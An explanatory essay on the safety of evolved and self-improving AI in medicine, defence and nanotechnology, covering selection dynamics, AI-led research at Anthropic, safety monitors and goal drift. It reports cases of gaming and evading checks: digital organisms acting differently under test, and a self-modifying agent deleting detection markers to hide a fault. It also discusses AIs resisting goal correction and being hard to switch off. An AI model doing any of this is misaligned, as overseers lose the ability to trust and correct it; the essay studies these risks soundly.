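# Evolved and self-improving AI in medicine, defence and nanotechnology

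## What counts as evolved or self-improving AI, and which roles are critical?

Evolved AI is software produced by repeated trial and selection. A computer generates many candidate programs, scores them, keeps the best, and alters those to make new candidates. Self-improving AI changes its own weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour), code, memory or tools to perform better, or designs its successor. Some systems fit both definitions, but an evolved program may never change after release, and a self-improving system may use methods other than evolution.

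Engineers have evolved controllers for machines since at least the early 1990s, when Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada at EPFL in Switzerland evolved the control system of a small robot called Khepera. More recently, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have begun to alter the candidate programs, and AI companies have given their models a growing share of the work of building the next model. Even if the resulting systems work, they may not belong in hospitals, weapons or machines that build at the molecular scale. A bad evolved program that schedules server jobs wastes some electricity, while one that runs a ventilator can kill a patient before a nurse can intervene.

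### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an engineer needs a controller for the heater of a hospital incubator, which should hold a newborn's skin at 36.5 °C. At each moment *t* the controller reads the temperature *T*, works out the error *e* = 36.5 − *T*, and sets the heater power to

*u*(*t*) = *a*·*e*(*t*) + *b*·[*e*(1) + *e*(2) + … + *e*(*t*)]

The number *a* sets how strongly the heater responds to the current error, and *b* sets how strongly it responds to error accumulated over time. The engineer could derive good values from the physics of the box, or she could evolve them.

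She starts with a population of, say, fifty random pairs (*a*, *b*), most of which perform badly. In the variation step, the computer copies the pairs with small random changes, sometimes taking *a* from one parent and *b* from another, until it has fifty more. It then runs all hundred through a simulated night and scores them using the fitness function *F* = −[|*e*(1)| + |*e*(2)| + … + |*e*(*n*)|]. A controller that holds the temperature at exactly 36.5 °C scores zero, and any other scores less. In the selection step, the computer keeps the fifty best pairs. It then repeats the process from these survivors, perhaps a few hundred times.

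Nobody has to understand why a pair of numbers scores best. That hardly matters with two numbers, since any control engineer can interpret them. But if a neural network with a million weights replaces them, the same loop produces a controller that scores well but its maker can't interpret.

The loop also does not select for anything the fitness function leaves out. *F* measures only temperature error, so a controller that switches the heater on and off until it burns out scores no worse for it. And if nobody opened the incubator door during the simulated night, no candidate was tested against a draught.

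AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind unveiled in May 2025, runs this loop on whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model takes some of the better programs in the population and makes sensible edits to their code, rather than changing characters at random. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and gives it a numerical score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an account of using the system on encryption code for Google's AI chips, adds that only top-ranked programs that are also correct go back into the population. The selection rule also preserves some variety among them, for instance in length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

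Much of the human work has moved into the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed no more than a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer the search towards valid solutions. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to score a solution, and a fitness function for keeping a patient well would presumably be much harder to get right.

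### Four cases

For the question of control, it matters less whether a system evolved than whether it is still changing, and who decides on the changes.

An evolved and frozen system no longer changes once its makers release it. AlphaEvolve's products fit this description because the search ends and leaves a fixed file of code that people can read and test. By late 2026 this is working technology. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known solutions in most cases and beat them in several, and Google has used evolved programs to schedule jobs in its data centres. AlphaEvolve does best where the score is smooth, meaning that small improvements in a program produce small improvements in score, and it sometimes struggles elsewhere. This limit is worrying for safety work, because a score that depends on rare fatal failures is far from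 smooth.

Applying the mathematical successes to machines raises another problem. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for a mathematical object within a time limit, for example 100 seconds. They concede that such programs are hard to interpret, but this matters little to them because a mathematician can study the resulting object on its own. With a controller, the evolved program itself goes into the incubator, and someone has to vouch for everything it will do there.

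Learning in service means changing after release, while the system is in use. The incubator would do this if it went on adjusting *a* and *b* from the readings of each baby it warmed. Spam filters and recommendation engines have worked this way for years, but language models mostly have not. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls them fundamentally static because they cannot adapt their internal parameters when they meet a new task. When a chatbot seems to have improved overnight, its maker has usually replaced one frozen model with another. Learning in service can also be tightly limited, as in the incubator, where the engineer writes the update rule in advance, only two numbers change, and she can cap both.

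An agent that rewrites itself has far more room. An agent, in current usage, is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Gao and colleagues write one as Π = (Γ, ψ, *C*, *W*), where Γ is the control flow, ψ the underlying model, *C* the context (its prompt and memory) and *W* the tools. After a task there is a record τ of what the agent did and some feedback *r*. A self-evolving strategy is then a function

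*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′

that turns the old agent into a new one, and all four components may differ. To count, the change has to come from the agent's experience, it has to last, and the agent must be able to initiate some of its own learning. A chatbot that follows an instruction for one conversation and then forgets it doesn't qualify.

Gao and colleagues also separate changes that happen during a task from changes that happen between tasks. The distinction matters a great deal for a ventilator or a missile battery, because an engineer can inspect a change made between tasks before the system goes back to work, whereas a change made during a task takes effect before anyone sees it. According to the survey, fully autonomous self-evolution was still an aspiration in 2025, and existing methods ranged upwards from modest ones, such as improving a prompt from feedback.

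AI that helps design its successor is the case with the most recent evidence, nearly all of it from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, meaning a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to measure how far away that end point is. It used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning that a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises while the AI completes most of the task.

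Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Anthropic cautioned that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a fully autonomous system as one that identifies a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person.

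The 26% figure is a rough estimate that Anthropic compiled from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, provided outside evidence after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the 1.9 estimate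 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. In informal polls and interviews, employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overstate how much the model helps or individual output isn't what limits the pace of development.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The two organisations agree on autonomy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described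 "signs of life". They agree less on how close the models are to Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Experts disagreed about how to interpret this trend before any of these figures existed. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, some observers see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months fits poorly with the second view, even after allowing generously for the method's weaknesses. It doesn't establish that full automation is on the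 way, since people still supervised the work that Claude led.

One system can combine several of these cases. AlphaEvolve has sped up code that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A future model might be designed largely by its predecessor, released with frozen weights, and then run inside an agent that edits its own memory. A hospital that asked only whether the model was frozen would correctly be told yes, but would not learn that the agent can still change.

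### Critical roles

A role is critical if failure in it can kill or do irreversible damage before people can step in. An AI that suggests a ventilator setting for a doctor to confirm has a different role from one that changes the setting itself, even if the software is identical.

Four properties make a role more or less critical. Severity is how much harm the worst plausible failure would do. Speed is how quickly harm follows a failure, which determines how long people have to react. Irreversibility is how much of the harm is permanent. The fourth is the lack of a fallback state, a harmless condition that people can switch the system to. A lift has one because it can stop with its brakes on, but an airliner at cruising height has nothing comparable.

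The table compares a ventilator, an air-defence battery and a molecular manufacturing system. A ventilator breathes for a patient who can't. An air-defence battery is a group of radars and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A molecular manufacturing system would build products by putting molecules in chosen places, but nobody has built a general-purpose one, so its column is conjecture.

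| | Ventilator | Air-defence battery | Molecular manufacturing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or brain damage for one patient, or for many if all units share a software fault | Deaths of everyone aboard a misidentified aircraft, or of people under a missile that gets through | Unknown: from a spoiled batch to a toxic or self-copying product |
| Speed | Minutes | Seconds to minutes | Unknown: depends on the chemistry and on whether products can copy themselves |
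| Irreversibility | Total for death, low for a wrong setting that staff catch early | Total once an interceptor hits | Low inside a sealed plant, possibly total after a release |
| Fallback state | Yes, if staff are there to pump air by hand | Partial: holding fire is harmless only when nothing hostile is coming | Shutting off power and raw material in a sealed plant; none after a release |

The ventilator looks like the mildest case, but its column still depends on a person. Switching the machine off is harmful, so the fallback is a nurse with a hand-operated bag, who may be busy with another patient at night. In air defence, the fallback state is easy to reach but may not be safe. In molecular manufacturing, nearly everything depends on containment, which is more a property of the plant than of the AI that runs it.

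Learning while in use can raise severity in all three columns. If ventilators across a country share what they learn, one bad update reaches all of them at once.

### Safety terms and developmental risk

Engineers have standard terms for discussing such roles. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a heater stuck at full power, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions in which someone has shown a system to be safe; for the evolved incubator controller, it would require the door to be closed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Assurance is the work of building justified confidence that the system is safe enough for that use.

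A safety monitor is a simpler, independent component that can block or override the AI's commands. A ventilator's relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the software commands. Anthropic uses a far more complex monitor for a similar purpose on its main internal platform, where roughly 30,000 AI agents work. It checks every action before the action takes effect, usually within seconds. Raj reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or over 21,000 that month. A delay of seconds is acceptable for an agent that writes code but may be too long for an air-defence battery.

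Developmental risk is risk that comes from how a system was produced or from its continuing to change, whether or not it has misbehaved yet. Suppose a hospital can choose between two incubator controllers, one that an engineer derived from the physics and one that the evolutionary loop produced, and both have run for 10,000 hours without an incident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued in 2001 that a system's history can be a reason to refuse it control even when its record is clean.

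The sceptic seems right that if the loop found exactly the values of *a* and *b* that the engineer derived, the two controllers would be the same and there would be no reason to prefer either. But that argument depends on being able to check the whole controller by reading it, which anyone can do with two numbers and nobody can do with a million weights. Testing is also limited, because 10,000 quiet hours cover only the conditions that happened to come up. A high score on nights with the door shut therefore gives very little reason to expect decent behaviour when the door opens, while the engineer's derivation gives some.

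So the dispute is largely about how much an inspector can learn from the finished system itself. A frozen system at least doesn't change during the inspection. If the controller has been learning in service, a series of earlier versions accumulated the 10,000 clean hours, and the version that will warm the next baby may have no record.

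## Why might the way an AI was produced make it unsafe?

Writers on AI safety have offered three reasons why a hospital might turn down a controller with a clean record. Selection may remove safeguards that the score doesn't measure. Competition may favour AI systems that protect themselves. And a system that edits itself may come to pursue something its makers never intended. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and they don't all apply to the same systems.

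### What the score leaves out

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined evolving an AI by copying it many times, changing the copies at random, having them play chess, and breeding from the winners. He argued that this process removes any feature the AI doesn't immediately use to play chess, including any concern for people. Because the changes are random, nobody knows in advance that one will break something valuable, and nobody tests for the loss afterwards. If the broken feature used computing time, the damage even looks like an improvement, because the AI now plays slightly better.

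Yudkowsky expected that whatever goals the chess AI began with, evolution would leave it with only the goal of winning at chess. The AI would evolve an instinct for protecting pawns, which its opponents attack, but none for protecting its own memory, which nothing in the game threatens. A wish to reproduce would add nothing, since the AI could reproduce only by winning. He therefore did not expect it to turn into a predator, and he thought many people were wrong to assume that evolution automatically gives a system a survival instinct and a wish to reproduce.

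He gave no figures for how quickly a feature disappears, but a simple model of the incubator allows an estimate. Suppose some candidate controllers contain a routine that cuts the heater for a moment every few minutes and compares two temperature sensors, in case one has come loose from the baby's skin. The pauses slightly reduce accuracy. The fitness function measures only temperature error, and no sensor ever comes loose in the simulation, so the routine only lowers a candidate's score. Say that candidates with the routine leave 98 copies for every 100 left by candidates without it, and that 99% of the first generation has it.

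The odds that a candidate has the routine start at 99 to 1. Each generation multiplies them by 0.98, so after *n* generations

odds = 99 × 0.98ⁿ

The odds reach 1, which is half the population, when *n* = ln 99 / −ln 0.98, or about 227. Falling from half to 1% takes just as long.

| Generation | Share of candidates with the routine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 227 | 50% |
| 300 | 19% |
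| 455 | 1% |

The loss is easy to miss at first. After 100 generations, an engineer who inspected ten random candidates would have about an even chance of finding the routine in all ten. The speed of the loss depends on how much of a disadvantage the routine carries. At 10%, the routine falls to half the population in about 44 generations, and at 0.2% it takes about 2,300. The model also assumes a large population and perfect copying. If one copy in 200 instead breaks the routine and nothing repairs it, even a routine that carries no disadvantage drops from 99% to half the population in about 136 generations.

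The engineer could preserve the routine by letting sensors come loose in the simulation, but she would have to make this happen more often than it does in real hospitals. Suppose each candidate gets its own simulated night, and a candidate without the routine leaves no copies if its sensor slips. The routine's benefit then outweighs its 2% disadvantage only if sensors slip on more than one night in 50. In a real hospital they might slip on one night in 10,000, so selection in a realistic simulation would still eliminate the routine. If she makes the sensor slip on one night in ten, the routine climbs from 1% of the population back to half in about 54 generations, but she can exaggerate only the hazards she has thought of.

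Yudkowsky put the same requirement in words. The tournament has to select for a feature to preserve it, and has to test candidates in different contexts to preserve any sense of when the feature matters. He doubted that a self-contained test could offer contexts as varied as the real world. Under the heading "Evolution is Not Safe", he wrote that he could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. He thought directed evolution, in which people or an AI deliberately run the tournament, might work but would still be "substantially less safe than self-modification".

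Yudkowsky ranked self-modifying AI as safer than evolved AI because a self-modifying AI can examine a change before making it and reject one that would damage something it values. No experiment supported this ranking, and Yudkowsky was not neutral, because he wrote for the Singularity Institute, which preferred self-modifying AI and had no plans to use evolution.

He did describe a form of directed evolution that would probably be acceptable. The project would evolve components separately, keep the goal system out of the mutations, use training scenarios that test for the wanted behaviour, and screen each candidate as early as possible. He also suggested screening twice, first with a tenth of the computing capacity and then with all of it. If anything harmful got past the weaker screen, the project should treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the tournament. He reasoned that many failures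 would get past the weaker screen alone before one got past both. That seems sound unless both screens miss the same problems. For example, neither would catch the missing sensor check if nobody had thought about loose sensors.

Keeping the safeguard outside the code that mutates is probably the most useful of these measures for real machines. A ventilator's relief valve, for example, is not part of the candidate programs, so evolving them cannot remove it.

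AlphaEvolve has weakened Yudkowsky's premise that evolution changes programs blindly, because its language model may recognise a sensor check and leave it alone. He also found it hard to imagine a mature AI using evolution for anything much bigger than a sorting routine, a prediction that has held up poorly. But AlphaEvolve still selects programs by score. If one edit in a thousand drops the sensor check and the new program scores better, AlphaEvolve keeps that program unless the evaluator tests for the check.

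Human engineers also remove safeguards, often to save money, but an engineer who deletes a sensor check generally knows she has done so, and her colleagues can ask her why. When an evolutionary or self-improvement loop deletes the check, nobody knows. Freezing the system afterwards doesn't restore the check. Readable code helps because an inspector can look for the check in an evolved program of a few hundred lines, but not in a million weights.

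### Does selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects selection to produce the drives that Yudkowsky said it need not produce. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) focuses on markets and arms races more than on laboratory tournaments. In those settings, companies and governments copy the AI systems that do well and drop the others.

His starting point is three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in frequency. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation is

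Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the amount of the trait that a system has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and the bars mark averages. A trait spreads if the systems with more of it leave more copies. The sensor check died out because the covariance was negative in that simulation.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. This definition is so broad that an AI that automates someone's job can count as selfish. His examples show how such traits might spread without anyone wanting them. If one AI system is simple to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance, people will more often switch off the simple one, so the entangled kind survives. This could happen with a ventilator controller that a hospital's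 alarms and records have come to depend on. Similarly, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will tend to outperform it.

Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that AIs would cooperate with humans. Animals return favours when they expect something back, and people would have little to offer an AI that surpassed them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups of cooperators can beat other groups, but a group of only AIs would eventually outcompete one that included humans. He accepts that very intelligent systems might reason their way to morality, but counting on that requires believing that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the AIs would act on them.

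Lewontin's conditions can hold while selection is too weak to matter. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue either that it won't happen or that it will be weak, which would mean slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. Frozen ventilator controllers come fairly close to this if a handful of manufacturers each release a new version every few years. Agents that copy and edit themselves every hour, and compete for computing time, are at the other extreme. So the argument applies much more strongly to populations of changing agents than to a single approved device.

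The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify why some variants spread faster. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more offspring, whereas dog breeders decide which animals reproduce, and for many breeds they have chosen meek and obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones. Both are natural selection by Lewontin's definition. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks starts from this broad definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

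Boudry and Friederich regard present AI systems as domesticated because people control which ones get built, copied and released. Hendrycks had anticipated this point, arguing that developers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, often over what they would ideally choose, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little in practice. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, where competing companies have made flying much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and nobody fully understands how it works inside.

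Aviation seems a fair comparison for intensive care, where a manufacturer whose ventilators killed patients could expect lawsuits and lost sales, but a poor one for weapons. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because an army that selects its AI systems for lethality will get lethal systems, much as people who bred dogs for fighting got vicious dogs.

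Breeders can also select only for traits they can detect. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. The potatoes' toxicity had nothing to do with selfishness. The breeders missed it because they weren't measuring it, as in Yudkowsky's chess problem.

A more troubling possibility is an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. The two philosophers object that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A properly Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The vanishing sensor check shows that designers can miss a slow change in something they don't measure, but Hendrycks still has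 to establish, for each setting, that selfish systems would leave more copies.

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they escaped human control of their copying. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral and think that competition among such systems could gravely endanger human societies. They add that self-improving AIs would probably plan their own development, so selection would not be blind even then. That would not necessarily make them safe, because dogs became docile under breeders who wanted docile dogs, and an AI that chose its own successors might select for other traits. Boudry and Friederich also pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself, but this is less reassuring now that Claude does a growing share of the research at Anthropic.

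Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further in rejecting the idea of selfish AI. Organisms care about survival, he argues, because they must constantly rebuild themselves and die if they stop. A language model doesn't maintain itself and would do nothing to restore power after an outage. People select technology for usefulness, which makes AI submissive and even sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. He also criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which is far more pessimistic than the 2001 text.

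Submissiveness can itself be dangerous. Heylighen acknowledges that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of suicide. An AI adviser in intensive care that agreed with a tired doctor's wrong guess would be useless as a check on the doctor. Hendrycks would add that selecting for usefulness also rewards systems that only appear useful, especially where users can't judge the result.

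Heylighen's argument also covers fewer systems than his conclusion suggests. He relies on language models learning human values from human text and on their weights staying fixed after training. But an evolved network that controls a heater isn't trained on human text, and an agent that keeps rewriting its own weights doesn't have fixed weights. He does make it hard to believe that selection leads to selfishness by default, but he doesn't address the simpler danger of a system that has no selfish goals and has lost its sensor check.

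### Goals that change under self-modification

A system that edits itself to improve its skills can just as easily damage its goals. Yudkowsky called this the oldest problem in the field. In Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, one rule raised its own rating by recording itself as the source of other rules' discoveries. Lenat had to put some code where the program couldn't change it.

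However, there is a well-known reason to expect capable systems to guard their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is to protect the utility function, the measure by which an agent ranks outcomes. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, it would resist because the change would lead it to play less chess.

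The reasoning works for almost any goal. Suppose an agent has utility function *U* and is considering an edit that would replace it with *V*. It has to decide now, while it still has *U*, so it compares

E[*U* | keep *U*] with E[*U* | switch to *V*]

that is, how much *U* it expects in each case. After the switch, its future self would work for *V* and would usually produce less *U*, so the agent refuses. Self-Aware Systems lists a few exceptions, all of which follow the same rule. An agent that has run out of money might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In each case, the agent expects to do better by its present goals if it lets them change.

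For a hospital or an army, goals that can't drift are reassuring only if they were right to begin with, because people will struggle to correct them. A capable agent might run the incubator with the earlier fitness function as its utility function. If a nurse noticed that it never paused to check the sensors and asked the manufacturer to make it value safety as well, then by Omohundro's reasoning the agent would resist, because checking the sensors means slightly worse temperature control.

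The agent must also predict the effects of its edits correctly. Even if it doesn't want to change its goals, it may do so by accident, for example by compressing its memory and losing the reason for a rule. Suppose each edit independently has a one in a thousand chance of altering the goals without the agent noticing. The chance that the goals survive *n* edits is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 693 edits. At one edit an hour, that takes about 29 days.

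If a self-improving agent accidentally changes its own goals, nothing in Omohundro's argument implies that it will change them back. It will judge further edits by the altered goals, so the tendency that was supposed to prevent drift will instead preserve the accidental change, at least until another accident.

Yudkowsky proposed a partial safeguard. An AI should treat any edit that touches its goal system as possibly dangerous, and shouldn't make the edit if it can't foresee the consequences. The ban would loosen only as the AI got better at prediction. This is a sensible rule, but it depends on the AI recognising which edits affect its goals and knowing how far to trust its own predictions. An overconfident AI would break the rule while believing it was following it. The riskiest systems may therefore be those capable enough to rewrite themselves but not to foresee the results.

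It isn't clear that present systems have a utility function to protect. Heylighen argues that no real intelligence could run on one, because an agent that weighed every possible step towards a single goal would never finish. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. He concludes that language models draw on many partly conflicting values picked up from human text, and that the feared drives for power and self-preservation won't appear. If he is right, there is less reason to fear that an AI will resist correction. But Omohundro's reason for expecting its goals to stay the same would no longer apply either, and a collection of learned values could shift a little with every edit.

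The two-number incubator controller is simpler still. It has no model of itself and can't protect anything, so if it learns while in use, only the engineer's caps limit how far it drifts.

One way to catch drift is to compare an AI with a version that hasn't changed. Yudkowsky suggested keeping copies of the original AI, with its original goals, to watch for problems in communities of evolving AIs. A hospital could similarly run the approved version alongside the current one and check for disagreements. Staff would have to investigate these by hand, because the versions would also disagree if the current one had improved.

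He also proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input with its exact timing, so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment, including when its goals changed. He expected only very well-funded projects to afford one. Checking an AI's whole history this way takes as much computing as the AI has used since it was first switched on.

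## What have evolved and self-modifying systems done in practice?

The incubator's vanishing sensor check is a thought experiment, but researchers have evolved real programs for decades. Since 2025 they have also measured how the safety of AI agents changes when the agents modify themselves. Both kinds of system have failed in ways that resemble Yudkowsky's prediction. Evolutionary methods have also produced an antenna that flew in space and code that runs in Google's data centres.

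### Loopholes in the score

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories from people who had evolved programs, robots and circuits. They think the most common surprise is that experimenters selected for something other than what they meant to. The collection can't show how often this happens, because the organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions.

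In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. Each plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. He expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These controllers applied so much force that the number overflowed the simulator's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to software that would presumably have wrecked the plane. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good. A smaller error in the simulator might have produced merely good results, giving him less reason to check.

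A program called GenProg repaired faulty software by evolving patches. Its fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and without any answers to compare against, the function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for resources. In one experiment, he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. These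 mutants passed the test and then copied themselves faster than their parents in the main environment.

The test deleted fast mutants unless they happened to stop on the test inputs, so it selected for programs that behaved differently under test. The programs didn't need to understand that they were being tested.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This is the most worrying of the three stories for anyone who approves medical devices, because a clean test result is poor evidence about a system that behaves differently in use.

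### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex avoided simulator errors by scoring every candidate on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his experiment on a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. He evolved the 1,800 bits that configured a 10 × 10 block of these cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible because the circuit had no clock and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second.

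Thompson started with 50 random circuits and scored each by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. None could do the task, and the best put out a constant 5 volts. An earlier attempt had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise a circuit's score. With the smoother score, the best circuit's output looked perfect on the oscilloscope after about 4,100 generations.

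Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the final circuit, from generation 5,000, were necessary. He held cells at constant values and kept them that way if performance didn't suffer. This left 32 cells. Some of those had no connected path to the output, so an engineer working from the circuit diagram would have removed them as useless, but holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

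The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit exploited the manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. Thompson suspected this too, but in his paper he only moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another candidate from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

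Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but said that success was not certain. This is the same remedy as letting sensors come loose in the incubator simulation, and it has the same limit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent system, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evolves agents that rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the newer system replaces the proof with a test. The agent is a Python program wrapped around a frozen language model. It starts with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

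In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. This agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. Weaker agents stay in the archive because their descendants sometimes outscore the best agents.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, while the original solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues had a fixed agent make all the changes instead, the gains soon tapered off, so self-modification contributed. The changes were mundane, such as letting the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or having it make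 several attempts and choose the best. They also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hadn't been used in the search. With that model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the original 19%.

Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists successors that reached 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. They used different language models, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from better self-modification.

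Zhang and colleagues also tried to have the system fix a fault in its language model. After very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed without running any. To detect this, the researchers put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call.

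One agent achieved the maximum score after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector had nothing to find, but the fault remained. The researchers had told it not to change the markers and had hidden the checking functions from it. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. It came from a line of agents that had tried fixes such as deleting the imaginary tool calls from the output.

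The equivalent in the incubator would be a controller that gets a perfect temperature score by disconnecting the thermometer. Zhang and colleagues could see what had happened because the archive records every change as readable code. They ran everything in isolated environments and found no evidence of malicious behaviour.

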